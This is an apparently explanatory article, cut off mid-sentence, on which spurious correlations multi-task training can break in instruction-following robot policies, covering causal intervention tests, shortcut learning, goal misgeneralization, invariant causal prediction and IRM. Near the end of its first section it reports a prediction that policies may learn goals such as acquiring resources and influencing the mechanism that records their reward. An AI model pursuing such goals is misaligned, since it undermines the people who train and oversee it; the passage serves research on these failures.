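# Which spurious correlations can training on many tasks break?

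## What does it mean for an instruction, rather than a cue, to drive behaviour?

An instruction-following agent, such as a robot that fetches whatever a person names, is a machine-learning system that receives a request in ordinary language, observes its surroundings and acts. Such agents learn either by copying recorded demonstrations (imitation learning) or by trial and error against a score for each attempt (reinforcement learning). Both methods train the agent to act correctly without checking what its actions depend on. If some feature of the surroundings accompanies the request throughout training, an agent can get everything right by responding to that feature, and nobody will notice until the feature no longer matches the request. One suggested remedy is to train the agent on many different tasks, in the hope that no such feature fits them all, but whether this works depends heavily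 on the feature.

A policy is the rule an agent has learned for choosing actions. It can be written as π(A | X, L), the probability of each possible action A given the scene X and the instruction L. The scene is everything the agent observes apart from the instruction. In robotics, the usual policy of this kind is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that has learned from images and text and that engineers then train further to output movements.

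### A cup, a bowl and three cues

Suppose a robot is at a table with a cup and a bowl on it. A person says "bring the cup" or "bring the bowl", and the right action is to fetch the object named. In training, three features of the robot's surroundings also predict the right action. Any such feature is a cue.

The first cue is a lamp, which often lights the object that the person wants. In one room the lit object is the wanted one nine times in ten, and in another only six times in ten. The lamp is a varying cue because its link to the right action differs from room to room.

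In one kitchen, people only ever ask for the cup, although a bowl is also on the table. Details of the scene, such as the kitchen's tiles, are therefore enough to predict the instruction before anyone speaks.

Last, an evaluator films every attempt to score it, and always points the camera at the requested object. The robot can see which way the camera faces. That direction matches the right action in every room and for every request, so it is a perfect fixed cue.

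A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. Here, one arrow runs from the instruction to the right action, because the words determine which object matters. Another runs to the right action from the positions of the cup and the bowl, because these determine where the arm must go. The instruction also has an arrow to the camera, because the evaluator hears the request and aims the camera accordingly, and a weaker arrow to the lamp. The kitchen instead has an arrow pointing to the instruction. No arrow runs directly from the lamp, tiles or camera to the right action, so changing any of them while the instruction stays fixed leaves the right action unchanged.

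Everything above describes the world. The robot has its own graph, in which the instruction, the lamp, the tiles and the camera could each have an arrow to the action it actually takes. Training determines which of those arrows exist, and several different sets of arrows would produce the same training score.

### Changing the words and nothing else

To find out which arrows a robot has, someone must intervene by setting one feature by hand, so that its usual link with other features is cut. The standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is a barometer. Low air pressure moves the dial and also brings the storm, so the dial predicts storms well. If someone turns the dial by hand, without regard to the pressure, the prediction fails. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting a variable to a value, as opposed to observing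 that it has that value. *Causation and Manipulability* stresses that setting and observing generally lead to different probabilities.

In this notation, the instruction causes the action in a given scene x if

P(A | do(L = "bring the cup"), X = x) ≠ P(A | do(L = "bring the bowl"), X = x).

An instruction L drives a robot's behaviour if changing L alone, with the scene held still, changes what the robot does. The test requires both changing the instruction deliberately and keeping the scene fixed. A robot that responds only to the camera would still fetch the cup whenever someone says "cup" if an evaluator hears each request and turns the camera towards the requested object. Its actions would correlate perfectly with the instructions in every recorded episode. Changing the words by hand would not expose the robot either, because the evaluator would turn the camera to match the new request.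 The robot would go to the wrong object only if the camera stayed where it was.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Encoded but Not in Control*, using four robot policies and simulated tabletop scenes from the LIBERO benchmark. With the usual instructions, the policies succeeded in at least 98% of trials. The researchers then kept the scene and the robot's starting position fixed and changed the instruction to name another object that was visible and within reach. The policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the requested one in at most 13%. The high success rate with the usual instructions was therefore almost no evidence that the instruction determined which object the robot went for.

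The instruction did have some effect on these policies' actions, so the inequality above held. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, success at the original task on the same scenes fell to between 49% and 87%, depending on the policy. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes a clearer example, which it calls an instruction shortcut. Some policies change direction when the instruction changes, but they reach for where the named object stood in training instead of where it stands now. Influence on the action is therefore too weak a standard. An instruction drives behaviour when each change of instruction, in a fixed scene, redirects the agent to what the new instruction specifies in that scene.

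The converse test keeps the words and changes the cue. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) formalises both tests by splitting the scene into U, the visual information the task requires, and Z, an irrelevant cue such as the camera angle. The intended policy is π(A | U, T), where T is the task specified in language, and the shortcut policy is π(A | U, Z). If training contains only the pairs (T₁, Z₁) and (T₂, Z₂), the two policies can behave identically on all of it. The crossed pairs (T₁, Z₂) and (T₂, Z₁) separate them. Gerigk and colleagues trained several models on the same two-task data and found that some followed the cue in the crossed pairs while others never did. Because the data fit both policies, each model's design and earlier training determined whether it followed the cue.

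The one-request kitchen also has real counterparts. In *LangForce* (2026), a model that received no instructions completed 44.6% of attempts across 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions. The scene was mostly enough to identify the task. By contrast, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points to a part of LIBERO in which a single scene supports ten goals, so only the instruction identifies the right one.

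Probability theory makes the kitchen's effect plain. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) treats the policy as a prior over actions, given what the robot sees, which the instruction then updates. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | x, l) = P(a | x) · P(l | a, x) / P(l | x).

In the kitchen, P(fetch the cup | x) is already 1 before anyone speaks, so hearing "bring the cup" doesn't change it. For "bring the bowl", the rule gives no answer. Nobody ever says it there, so P(l | x) is zero and the fraction is undefined. A robot that hears "bring the bowl" in that kitchen for the first time has to extrapolate, and its training data fit fetching the cup as well as fetching the bowl.

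### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and misgeneralized goals

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, either because it arises by chance or because a third variable drives both sides, as when a drop in air pressure causes both a falling barometer reading and a storm. Machine-learning researchers use the term more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found very few that relied on a causal definition. In most, whether a correlation counted as spurious depended on its consequences, such as whether it was relevant to the task or carried over to new data. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) informally defines a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that an analyst thinks should not matter.

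The looser usage is defensible. The kitchen does help to cause the request, and through it the right action, so a strict statistician might not call that link spurious. A link with no causal basis can also be dependable. Bell and Wang note that tides and moonlight vary together because the moon governs both, so either one is a fair guide to the other. For an instructed agent, it is useful to define a spurious correlation as a link between a cue and the right action that holds in training but need not hold in use. By that definition, the camera is harmless while an evaluator accompanies the robot, but becomes a problem when the robot works alone or someone points the camera elsewhere.

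"Shortcut" in its current sense goes back to Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020). *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests, whose examples come from the same source as the training data, but fail under more demanding conditions. In one example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always sit at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network passes a test on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes move, because it had learned locations. Using shape or counting white pixels would have worked equally well in training, since the moons are also smaller. Geirhos and colleagues observe that the network could not have inferred from its data which rule its makers intended. They also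 doubt that more data alone helps, since large datasets contain systematic biases too.

Goal misgeneralization is the form this takes in agents that act over many steps. An agent misgeneralizes its goal when it remains competent in a new situation but acts as though it were pursuing something other than what training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations, the best known of them in the video game CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and requires that the training feedback was correct. One of its agents earns reward by visiting coloured spheres in a certain order, and in training a partner that knows the order often leads the way. When the researchers substituted a partner that takes the spheres in a wrong order, the agent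 followed it around every obstacle and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe them. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability and usually less harmful.

Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system if its behaviour fits that goal, without claiming that the system has an inner aim. A robot has misgeneralized in this sense if someone asks for the cup and it approaches the bowl, grips it cleanly and delivers it because the camera happened to be facing the bowl.

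### The proposal

The remedy examined here is to train an agent on many goals, state each one in language, and reward the agent for reaching the goal named. A proxy such as "go to the lit object" may fit one goal or a handful of them. The argument is that no single cue should fit hundreds of goals in changing surroundings, whereas following the instruction would. This kind of training was long difficult because every goal needed its own reward function. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) showed in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* that a ready-made model that measures how well an image matches a description can supply the reward for many different descriptions.

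Shah and colleagues recommend more varied training data for much the same reason, but warn that designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) comes closest to stating both the proposal and its limit, predicting that a wider range of tasks will remove many spurious correlations but leave some in place.

The example of the cup and the bowl suggests which spurious correlations training on many tasks might break. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a distinguishing level as one where the true goal and the proxy require different behaviour. The lamp produces such episodes whenever it lights the wrong object, which happens more often in some rooms than in others. The theory of invariant prediction uses this variation between rooms. The kitchen produces no such episodes, but a few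 requests for the bowl there would create them. Here the variety has to come from more requests within the same scene, because if we added a hundred kitchens with a single request each, the robot could still memorise which request goes with each room.

Adding new requests does not break the correlation between where the camera points and which object is requested. Even with a thousand more objects, in any number of rooms, the evaluator will point the camera at each one as someone asks for it, so every new task fits "fetch what the camera faces" exactly as well as it fits "fetch what the person names". To separate the two rules, someone would have to point the camera away from the requested object.

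Including episodes that distinguish the instruction from the cue doesn't guarantee that an agent learns from them. That depends on how many there are, how easily the agent picks up the cue compared with the words, and how the training method handles those episodes. All else equal, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* predicts that policies will learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. It suggests that goals that might persist across a wide range of tasks include acquiring resources, which many real tasks require, and influencing the mechanism that records the reward.

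## How does variation between environments expose a spurious correlation?

If a lamp is a better guide in one room than in another, the difference appears in the training data, provided that each episode is labelled with its room. In the theory of invariant prediction, each room is an environment, which means a source of data with its own probability distribution, within which the theory treats all examples alike. Ordinary training ignores the room labels and minimises average error over all the data at once. Statisticians call this method empirical risk minimisation, and it is also known as pooled training.

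Datasets often lose the labels showing which environment each example came from before anyone trains a model on them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and MNIST's compilers shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. This made the two sets more alike, but it also destroyed the evidence of which features of a digit stay the same across writers.

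### A lamp in two rooms

Take the cup and the bowl again, with new numbers. A robot learns by copying a human demonstrator, who hears "bring the cup" and "bring the bowl" equally often. The demonstrator fetches the object named in 80% of episodes and takes the other one by mistake in the remaining 20%. An assistant watches where the demonstrator is heading and tries to light that object with a lamp. The lamp matches the demonstrated action in 95% of episodes in room A and 75% in room B. (The assistant has to follow the demonstrator here, not the request. A lamp that responded only to the request could never match the demonstrations more often than the request does.)

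If both rooms supply the same number of episodes, the lamp matches the demonstrated action in 85% of the pooled data and the instruction matches it in 80%, so pooled training favours the lamp. Even with both features available, the most accurate rule for the pooled data is to fetch whatever is lit, because when the lamp and the instruction disagree, the lamp is right about 59% of the time.

A robot that picks the lit object imitates the demonstrator well in rooms A and B, but it often picks something the speaker didn't request. The lamp also tends to light the objects the demonstrator picks by mistake, so it lights the requested object in only 77% of episodes in room A and 65% in room B. In a third room, where the lamp matched the demonstrator's choice only 10% of the time, this robot would nearly always fail, while a robot that followed the speaker's words would still match the demonstrator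 80% of the time.

The result is different when we look at each room separately. The table shows how likely the demonstrator is to fetch the cup, depending on what the robot takes into account. We assume that the assistant's mistakes are independent of the demonstrator's.

| What the robot takes into account | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| The request is for the cup | 80% | 80% |
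| The lamp is on the cup | 95% | 75% |
| The request is for the cup and the lamp is on the cup | 99% | 92% |
| The request is for the cup but the lamp is on the bowl | 17% | 57% |

When the words and the lamp conflict, the best guess is the lit object in room A and the named object in room B, so no rule that uses the lamp is the best possible in both rooms. In both rooms, the best rule that uses only the words is to fetch what the person names and expect to match the demonstrator four times in five. Unlike the lamp, the instruction is therefore an invariant predictor, which is a set of features for which the best prediction rule is the same in every environment.

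Now suppose that the lamp matches the demonstrated action in 85% of episodes in both rooms. Every combination of request, lamp and action occurs as often as before in the pooled data, so pooled training would arrive at the same lamp-following rule. But the rooms no longer differ, so every row of the table would have the same number in both columns. The lamp now passes the test of invariance, as the words do, and it predicts the demonstrations better than they do. The lamp is spurious because the assistant will not be there when the robot works alone, but nothing in the robot's data shows this.

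### Testing every set of features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, made this comparison into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction. It starts with a target Y, such as the demonstrated action, and a list of features X₁, …, X_p that might predict it. The central assumption is that for some subset S* of the features, the conditional distribution

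P(Yᵉ | Xᵉ_S*)

is the same in every environment e. The reason for expecting such a subset is causal. If S* contains all the direct causes of Y, and nobody interferes with the way in which those causes produce Y, then interventions elsewhere in the system leave the response of Y to its causes unchanged.

The procedure tests every possible subset of features, including the empty one, and discards those whose conditional distribution of Y differs between environments. It then reports only the features that all the surviving subsets have in common. If each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant subset with probability at most α, the reported set Ŝ satisfies

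P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

If the test does not reject S*, then S* is one of the sets that the procedure intersects, so the intersection contains nothing outside S*.

Peters and colleagues applied the method to experiments that switch off genes one at a time. One gene's activity is clearly more variable in the intervention data than in ordinary data, which rules out the empty set. The difference is no longer significant once they account for the activity of a particular second gene. The second gene is therefore a candidate cause of the first, and the procedure reports it unless another subset that has not been ruled out excludes it.

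The guarantee holds even when the environments are useless, but the procedure then identifies no causes. With one environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and the intersection is empty. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes that the data identify. Pooling environments can only shrink that set because it leaves fewer contrasts to test, but it also gives each test more data, so Peters and colleagues describe it as a trade-off.

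With the lamp at 95% and 75% in the two rooms, the procedure identifies no cause. The lamp fails the test, alone or together with the request. The request passes, but so does the empty set, because the demonstrator fetches the cup half the time in both rooms. The intersection of the passing sets is therefore empty. For the procedure to identify the request, the frequency of requests has to vary between rooms too. If people ask for the cup 70% of the time in room A and 30% in room B, the demonstrator fetches it 62% and 38% of the time. The empty set then fails, so only the request passes and the procedure identifies it as the cause.

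In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) shows that these two kinds of variation generally rule out different sets, although researchers often treat them as one requirement for "sufficiently diverse" environments. Descendant activation requires some environments to disturb the links between Y and its effects, so that no set containing an effect is invariant. The change in the lamp's reliability meets this condition. Parent activation requires some environments to disturb the causes of Y, so that no set missing a direct cause is invariant. The change in the mix of requests meets this one. When both conditions hold, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every direct cause of Y and none of its effects.

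So the direct causes are the smallest invariant set, but usually not the only one, because features that are neither causes nor effects can be added without breaking the invariance. In simulations with eight features, Patel's test accepted these larger sets 92% to 100% of the time. When Patel made parent activation fail in a larger simulation, the overlap between the reported features and the true causes fell from 0.41 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The procedure returned almost nothing, which is better than returning the wrong features.

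A failure of descendant activation is more dangerous for a robot. If the requests stay at 70% and 30% but the lamp matches the demonstrated action 85% of the time in both rooms, the request alone passes the test, and so does the request together with the lamp. Invariant causal prediction takes the intersection of these two sets, which is the request, so it still identifies the cause correctly. But a robot needs a rule for acting, and the most accurate invariant rule here uses both features and follows the lamp whenever they conflict.

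Two of the method's requirements matter in practice. First, Y must arise in the same way in every environment. If the demonstrators in room A obeyed 90% of requests and those in room B only 80%, the instruction would fail the test just as the lamp does. Second, researchers must not split the data into environments by outcome. Putting the episodes in which the demonstrator obeyed into one group and the rest into another would create one environment where the instruction is always right and one where it is always wrong. It is safe to split by something the action does not influence, such as the time of day when the episode began.

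### Learning the features as well

Invariant causal prediction needs a short list of meaningful variables. Even 20 features give more than a million subsets to test, and a robot's camera produces hundreds of thousands of pixels, none of which causes anything by itself. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced invariant risk minimization (IRM), which learns the features and the prediction rule together.

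The learner has two parts. A representation Φ turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Write Rᵉ for the average error in environment e. By definition, Φ elicits an invariant predictor if a single classifier w is optimal on top of Φ in all the environments at once. For the usual error measures, this means that the average value of Y given the features is the same in every environment, at least for feature values that occur in all of them. IRM looks for the most accurate predictor of this kind:

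minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w ∈ argmin_w̄ Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) for every training environment e.

This problem has two levels because each constraint is itself an optimisation. Given the features that Φ passes on, no other classifier w̄ may do better than w in environment e. The outer level minimises total error among the representations that meet all the constraints. Without this outer level, a representation that discards everything would be acceptable, since a constant is invariant. If Φ passes on only the lamp, the best classifier has 95% confidence in room A and 75% in room B, so no single w is optimal in both. If Φ passes on only the words, the best classifier has 80% confidence in both rooms, so IRM would choose the words. If the lamp instead gave 85% confidence in both rooms, it would also meet the constraints and have lower error than the words, so IRM would choose the lamp,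 as pooled training does.

David Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, has since put the condition more compactly. If the error measure is cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, and w can be any function, the constraint reduces to

Y ⊥ E | Φ(X),

as Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, writes it. Here E is the environment. Once the robot knows the features, learning which room it is in tells it nothing more about the action.

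A numerical example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how far pooled training can go wrong. A cause X₁ produces Y, and Y produces an effect X₂:

X₁ ← Gaussian(0, σ²)

Y ← X₁ + Gaussian(0, σ²)

X₂ ← Y + Gaussian(0, 1)

The variance σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. A regression of Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on both variables gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). These weights are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second, so a regression on the pooled data relies almost entirely on X₂, which is an effect of Y. If someone then sets X₂ to a million, the pooled regression's prediction is off by nearly a million, while the regression on X₁ alone is unaffected. Invariant causal prediction doesn't work here either, because it requires the errors to have the same distribution in every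 environment, and the noise in Y differs between these two. IRM requires only that the best prediction stay the same across environments.

The two-level problem is hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraints with a penalty. Their practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at the number w = 1.0 and trains only Φ:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w | w=1.0} Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ.

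The gradient measures how much multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would change the error in environment e. If the gradient is zero, the outputs already have the best scale for that environment. λ is the penalty's weight, and setting it to 0 reduces the method to pooled training.

In the lamp example, the pooled rule has 85% confidence in the lit object, which is too low for room A and too high for room B. The gradient is about −0.17 in room A and +0.17 in room B. These cancel when added, so pooled training leaves the rule unchanged, but the penalty sums their squares, which gives 0.06. A rule that has 80% confidence in the named object has a gradient of zero in both rooms. Its cross-entropy is higher, at 0.50 per room against 0.42 for the lamp rule, so its penalised objective is lower only if λ is above about 2.6. Training could also reach other rules,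 and because the penalised objective is non-convex, the outcome can depend on where training starts.

Ignoring a spurious cue can reduce accuracy. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier of cows and camels, which appear on their usual backgrounds, grass and sand, 95% of the time in one environment and 70% in another. An invariant predictor ignores the background. That is the safest choice if the next environment reverses the link, but it wastes information wherever the animals still appear on their usual backgrounds more often than not. This loss is easier to accept for an instructed robot, because the extra accuracy from the lamp comes from predicting when the demonstrator will disobey, which nobody wants the robot to copy.

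### Coloured digits

The 2019 experiment that made IRM well known is now mainly of historical interest. Arjovsky and colleagues built a version of MNIST in which the task is to say whether a digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). They flipped the correct label in 25% of cases, so even perfect shape recognition would be right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green so that colour agreed with the resulting label in 80% of examples in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

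The design matches the lamp example, with shape replacing the instruction and colour replacing the lamp. In the pooled training data, colour gives the right answer 85% of the time and shape 75%. Pooled training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments but 17.1% on the test environment, far below the 50% expected from guessing. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A model given only greyscale images, and so unable to use colour, reached 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test.

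IRM thus recovered most of the greyscale model's performance, although nobody had specified colour as the spurious cue. But the researchers had made the correlation unusually easy to detect, because there was only one such cue, its link to the label differed between the two training environments, and they knew which environment each image came from. The result shows that the principle can work with a neural network and raw images. Lopez-Paz now concedes that later evidence that IRM improves on pooled training was limited.

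### How many environments, and of what kind?

Two environments were enough for the lamp and for the coloured digits. For the general case, Arjovsky and colleagues proved a result, their Theorem 9, that demands many more. In it, Y depends linearly on some hidden variables Z₁, plus noise. The learner observes d numbers that mix Z₁ with other variables Z₂, and Z₂ may correlate with Z₁ and with the noise differently in each environment. Let the representation Φ have rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent combinations of the d numbers. Suppose that there are more than

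d − r + d/r

training environments and that they lie in "linear general position". Then any such Φ that elicits an invariant predictor in training also does so in every other environment that the theory allows.

General position means roughly that the environments do not repeat one another. Each new one removes a degree of freedom from the set of predictors that still look invariant. Two random halves of the same dataset do not qualify, because they have the same distribution. If d is 20 and r is 4, the formula gives 21, so the theorem requires at least 22 environments. If d is 1,000 and r is 10, it requires at least 1,091.

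Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic because the number of environments it requires grows in proportion to the size of the input. In their experiments, two environments were often enough. They suspect that in such problems a representation can give matching predictions in two different environments only if it captures the causal features. They could not prove a similar theorem for nonlinear models.

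The earlier theory also shows that the kind of variation can matter more than the number of environments. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues proved that one separate intervention on each variable other than Y identifies all the direct causes of Y. Two environments are also enough if one of them disturbs the noise in every variable other than Y at once by random amounts. With a suitable causal graph, a single intervention on the right cause is enough. Interventions on the effects of Y only rule those variables out as causes, and interventions on a variable unrelated to all the others provide no information.

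A third environment can help identify the invariant features when two environments are not enough. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling* tested this with small simulations of two features each, and *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) reports cases in which two different sets of features were invariant across the first two environments, but only one remained invariant after a third was added. In one case the larger set remained, which showed that the smaller set lacked a necessary feature. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) adds the condition that spurious features must not be able to compensate exactly for a missing invariant feature.

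Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, give the most detailed account of what makes a set of environments informative. They divide a space of d dimensions into k invariant dimensions, whose link to Y never changes, and d − k spurious ones. They measure the difference between environments by a separation γ. For each spurious feature, take its average value given the invariant features, and let Δⱼ be the range of that average across the environments. Then

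γ = √E[maxⱼ Δⱼ²],

where the expectation is over the invariant features. In the case that Zhou and colleagues analyse most fully, the spurious features follow the target with a strength that depends on the environment:

X_sp⁽ᵉ⁾ = μ⁽ᵉ⁾Y + noise.

The vector μ⁽ᵉ⁾ has one entry for each spurious feature, and γ is simply the largest difference between two environments in any one entry.

If μ⁽ᵉ⁾ is the same in every environment, γ is zero and all the environments have the same joint distribution. Every set of features then looks equally invariant, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no amount of data can identify the features that really are invariant. The lamp at 85% in both rooms is an example of this.

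A positive γ is still not enough, because two varying cues can combine into one that doesn't vary. Suppose a lamp's brightness and a buzzer's loudness both follow the demonstrator's action. Their strengths are 0.9 and 0.5 in room A, and 0.5 and 0.9 in room B. Each cue changes by 0.4, so γ is 0.4. But the sum of the two signals has a strength of 1.4 in both rooms. A learner that can combine its inputs can use this sum, and comparing the two rooms won't expose it. A third room where both strengths are 0.2 would expose it, because the sum's strength there falls to 0.4.

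To detect such hidden combinations, Zhou and colleagues collect the differences between all pairs of environments in a matrix:

F = Σ_{e<e′} (μ⁽ᵉ⁾ − μ⁽ᵉ′⁾)(μ⁽ᵉ⁾ − μ⁽ᵉ′⁾)ᵀ.

If F has full rank, d − k, every combination of spurious features changes between some pair of environments, and the invariant features are identifiable except in cases of coincidental cancellation. For rooms A and B alone, F has rows (0.16, −0.16) and (−0.16, 0.16), which are multiples of each other, so its rank is 1. With the third room, the rows are (0.74, 0.26) and (0.26, 0.74), and the rank is 2, as required. Since the rank of F is at most the number of environments minus one, the condition needs

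|E| ≥ d − k + 1

environments. That is two for one spurious dimension, three for two, and 17 when d is 20 and k is 4. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer environments can do if the spurious variation has a simple structure.

### Why a few dissimilar environments can beat many similar ones

These counts assume unlimited data. With limited data, the size of the differences matters as well. Zhou and colleagues show that, under some regularity conditions, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

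k(d − k) / (|E|γ²).

No method can reliably recover the invariant features well below this critical size, but once the size is well above it, the error shrinks steadily with more data. The formula also holds only if every direction of spurious variation, not just the largest, grows with γ.

Multiplying the data needed from each environment by the number of environments gives the total, which is proportional to k(d − k)/γ². The number of environments cancels out, but halving the separation γ quadruples the total. For example, one spurious dimension could be exposed with two environments, or with 20 that are only a tenth as far apart. The 20 environments would need 100 times as much data in total, or ten times as much from each.

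To see that the lamp is less reliable in one room than in the other, someone has to tell the difference from chance. If the true rates are 95% and 75%, about 24 episodes in each room make the gap twice its standard error. If they are 86% and 84%, it takes about 2,500 episodes in each room. Adding more rooms where the lamp is right about 85% of the time mostly repeats the same uninformative comparison. Adding one room where the assistant is careless helps more than adding all of those.

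However, environments can be too dissimilar. Comparing the best rule in two environments requires situations that occur in both. If the lamp and the words never conflict in room A, we can't learn there which one to follow when they do. Patel found that strong interventions also make statistical tests for invariance unreliable. Two natural tests wrongly rejected the true causes in 49% and 100% of trials, instead of the intended 5%, because they treated a change in the inputs as a change in how Y responds to them.

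Synthetic experiments by Zhou and colleagues fit the theory well. The data had 20 features, usually four of them invariant, and accuracy was the share of the invariant features that an algorithm selected. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased accuracy from 20%, the level expected from choosing four features at random, to 100%. Increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 raised it from 70% to 100%, and making the signal ten times stronger relative to the noise raised it from 75% to 93%. The factors can't be ranked precisely from these gains because the starting points differ. The standard set-up had only four environments, although the full-rank condition requires 17. Four could be enough because the algorithms chose among individual features and did not have to rule out every possible mixture of them.

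Zhou and colleagues' benchmark results are harder to interpret. They used coloured digits, CelebA (photographs of celebrities in which hair colour correlates with sex) and Waterbirds (pictures of birds whose species correlates with the background). They compared pooled training and IRM on all three datasets. On CelebA and Waterbirds they also tested group DRO, which minimises error in whichever group does worst. The table gives accuracy in the worst group, first in the setting they call low diversity and then in the one they call high diversity.

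| Dataset | Pooled training | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 54% → 76% | 61% → 84% | – |
| CelebA | 76% → 89% | 82% → 90% | 85% → 91% |
| Waterbirds | 68% → 84% | 74% → 86% | 79% → 87% |

Every method did better with high diversity. But for CelebA and Waterbirds, "high diversity" meant lowering the strength of the spurious correlation from 0.9 to zero in all the data. Any method should improve when the misleading correlation disappears, whether or not it compares environments. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a stand-in for γ. The coloured digits are a closer test, because there they varied the difference in colour reliability between the training environments, from 0 to 0.8. But if two environments of equal size differ by 0.8, colour is right in only 40% to 60% of the pooled examples, so pooled training gains little by using it. And with a difference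 of zero, IRM still beat pooled training by seven points. In theory, IRM has no advantage when the environments don't differ, so the gain must have come from something else.

More data also helped with the coloured digits. With a difference of 0.4 and 500 training images, accuracy in a new environment was 69% for pooled training, 72% for IRM and 82% for a greyscale model. With 2,000 images, accuracy rose to 90%, 91% and 93%. This test was evidently much easier than the 2019 test, in which pooled training scored 17.1%.

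### When the answer exists but is hard to find

Finding the invariant features can take an impractical amount of computation, even if the environments determine them uniquely. Gu and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-trivial invariant linear predictor exists across two environments, even when all the correlations are known exactly. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of features. The difficulty remains when there is a unique answer. The best linear predictor for the pooled data, however, can be found with routine algebra.

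Zhou and colleagues establish a similar barrier for randomly generated problems, but on a stronger assumption. They construct problems with a single invariant direction, using only two environments. An exhaustive search can recover this direction from a moderate number of examples, but it takes exponential time. Any fast algorithm that recovered it from a similar number would also solve the problem of picking out a few relevant variables among many, which they assume is hard. They took the idea from the planted clique problem, finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network, but they do not derive their assumption from it. In their synthetic experiments, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method to reach the same accuracy.

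Neither result implies that typical problems are this hard. The task is tractable if only a few features matter, for example, or if each spurious feature's correlation with the target changes visibly between environments. The lamp is an example of the second case, and a simple tally in each room exposes it. Zhou and colleagues use the same tally as a diagnostic for trained networks. They compute each learned feature's correlation with the target in every environment, find the range of those correlations, and take the median range over all features. For the coloured digits, the median was 0.12 with low diversity and 0.45 with high diversity. When it is small, they advise collecting data from more varied environments before collecting more from similar ones.

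## When does varying the task force a policy to use its instruction?

Invariant prediction is a theory for finding features whose link to the right answer is the same everywhere. Training on many tasks deliberately varies the link between the scene and the right action. If a cup and a bowl are on the same table, the right action is to fetch the cup in one task and the bowl in the other, so nothing about the table has a stable link to the right action.

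*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and Turner, 2015) states the theory for tasks instead of environments. It is reasonable to assume that the same rule holds across tasks when they are versions of one problem, such as predicting the same illness in several hospitals. For "bring the cup" and "bring the bowl", the same rule can hold only if the instruction is one of the predictors. The rule is then "fetch the object named" in both tasks.

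Unfortunately, other features can restore stability just as well. Call the task T, and let R be any feature that reveals T throughout training. Then

A ⊥ T | X, R,

because anyone who knows R already knows the task. The words are one such feature. If each room has a single request, the room is another, and so is the date if the demonstrators recorded one task per day. All of these pass the test of invariance, but the test is empty here. When every task counts as its own environment, no two environments share an instruction, so there is no case in which the rule could turn out to differ.

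Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, give a medical example of the same problem. A classifier diagnoses diseases from MRI scans, and different brands of scanner produce different images, so it might help to tell the classifier which brand took each scan. They prove that knowing the source can improve the predictions only if

I(Y; E | X) > 0,

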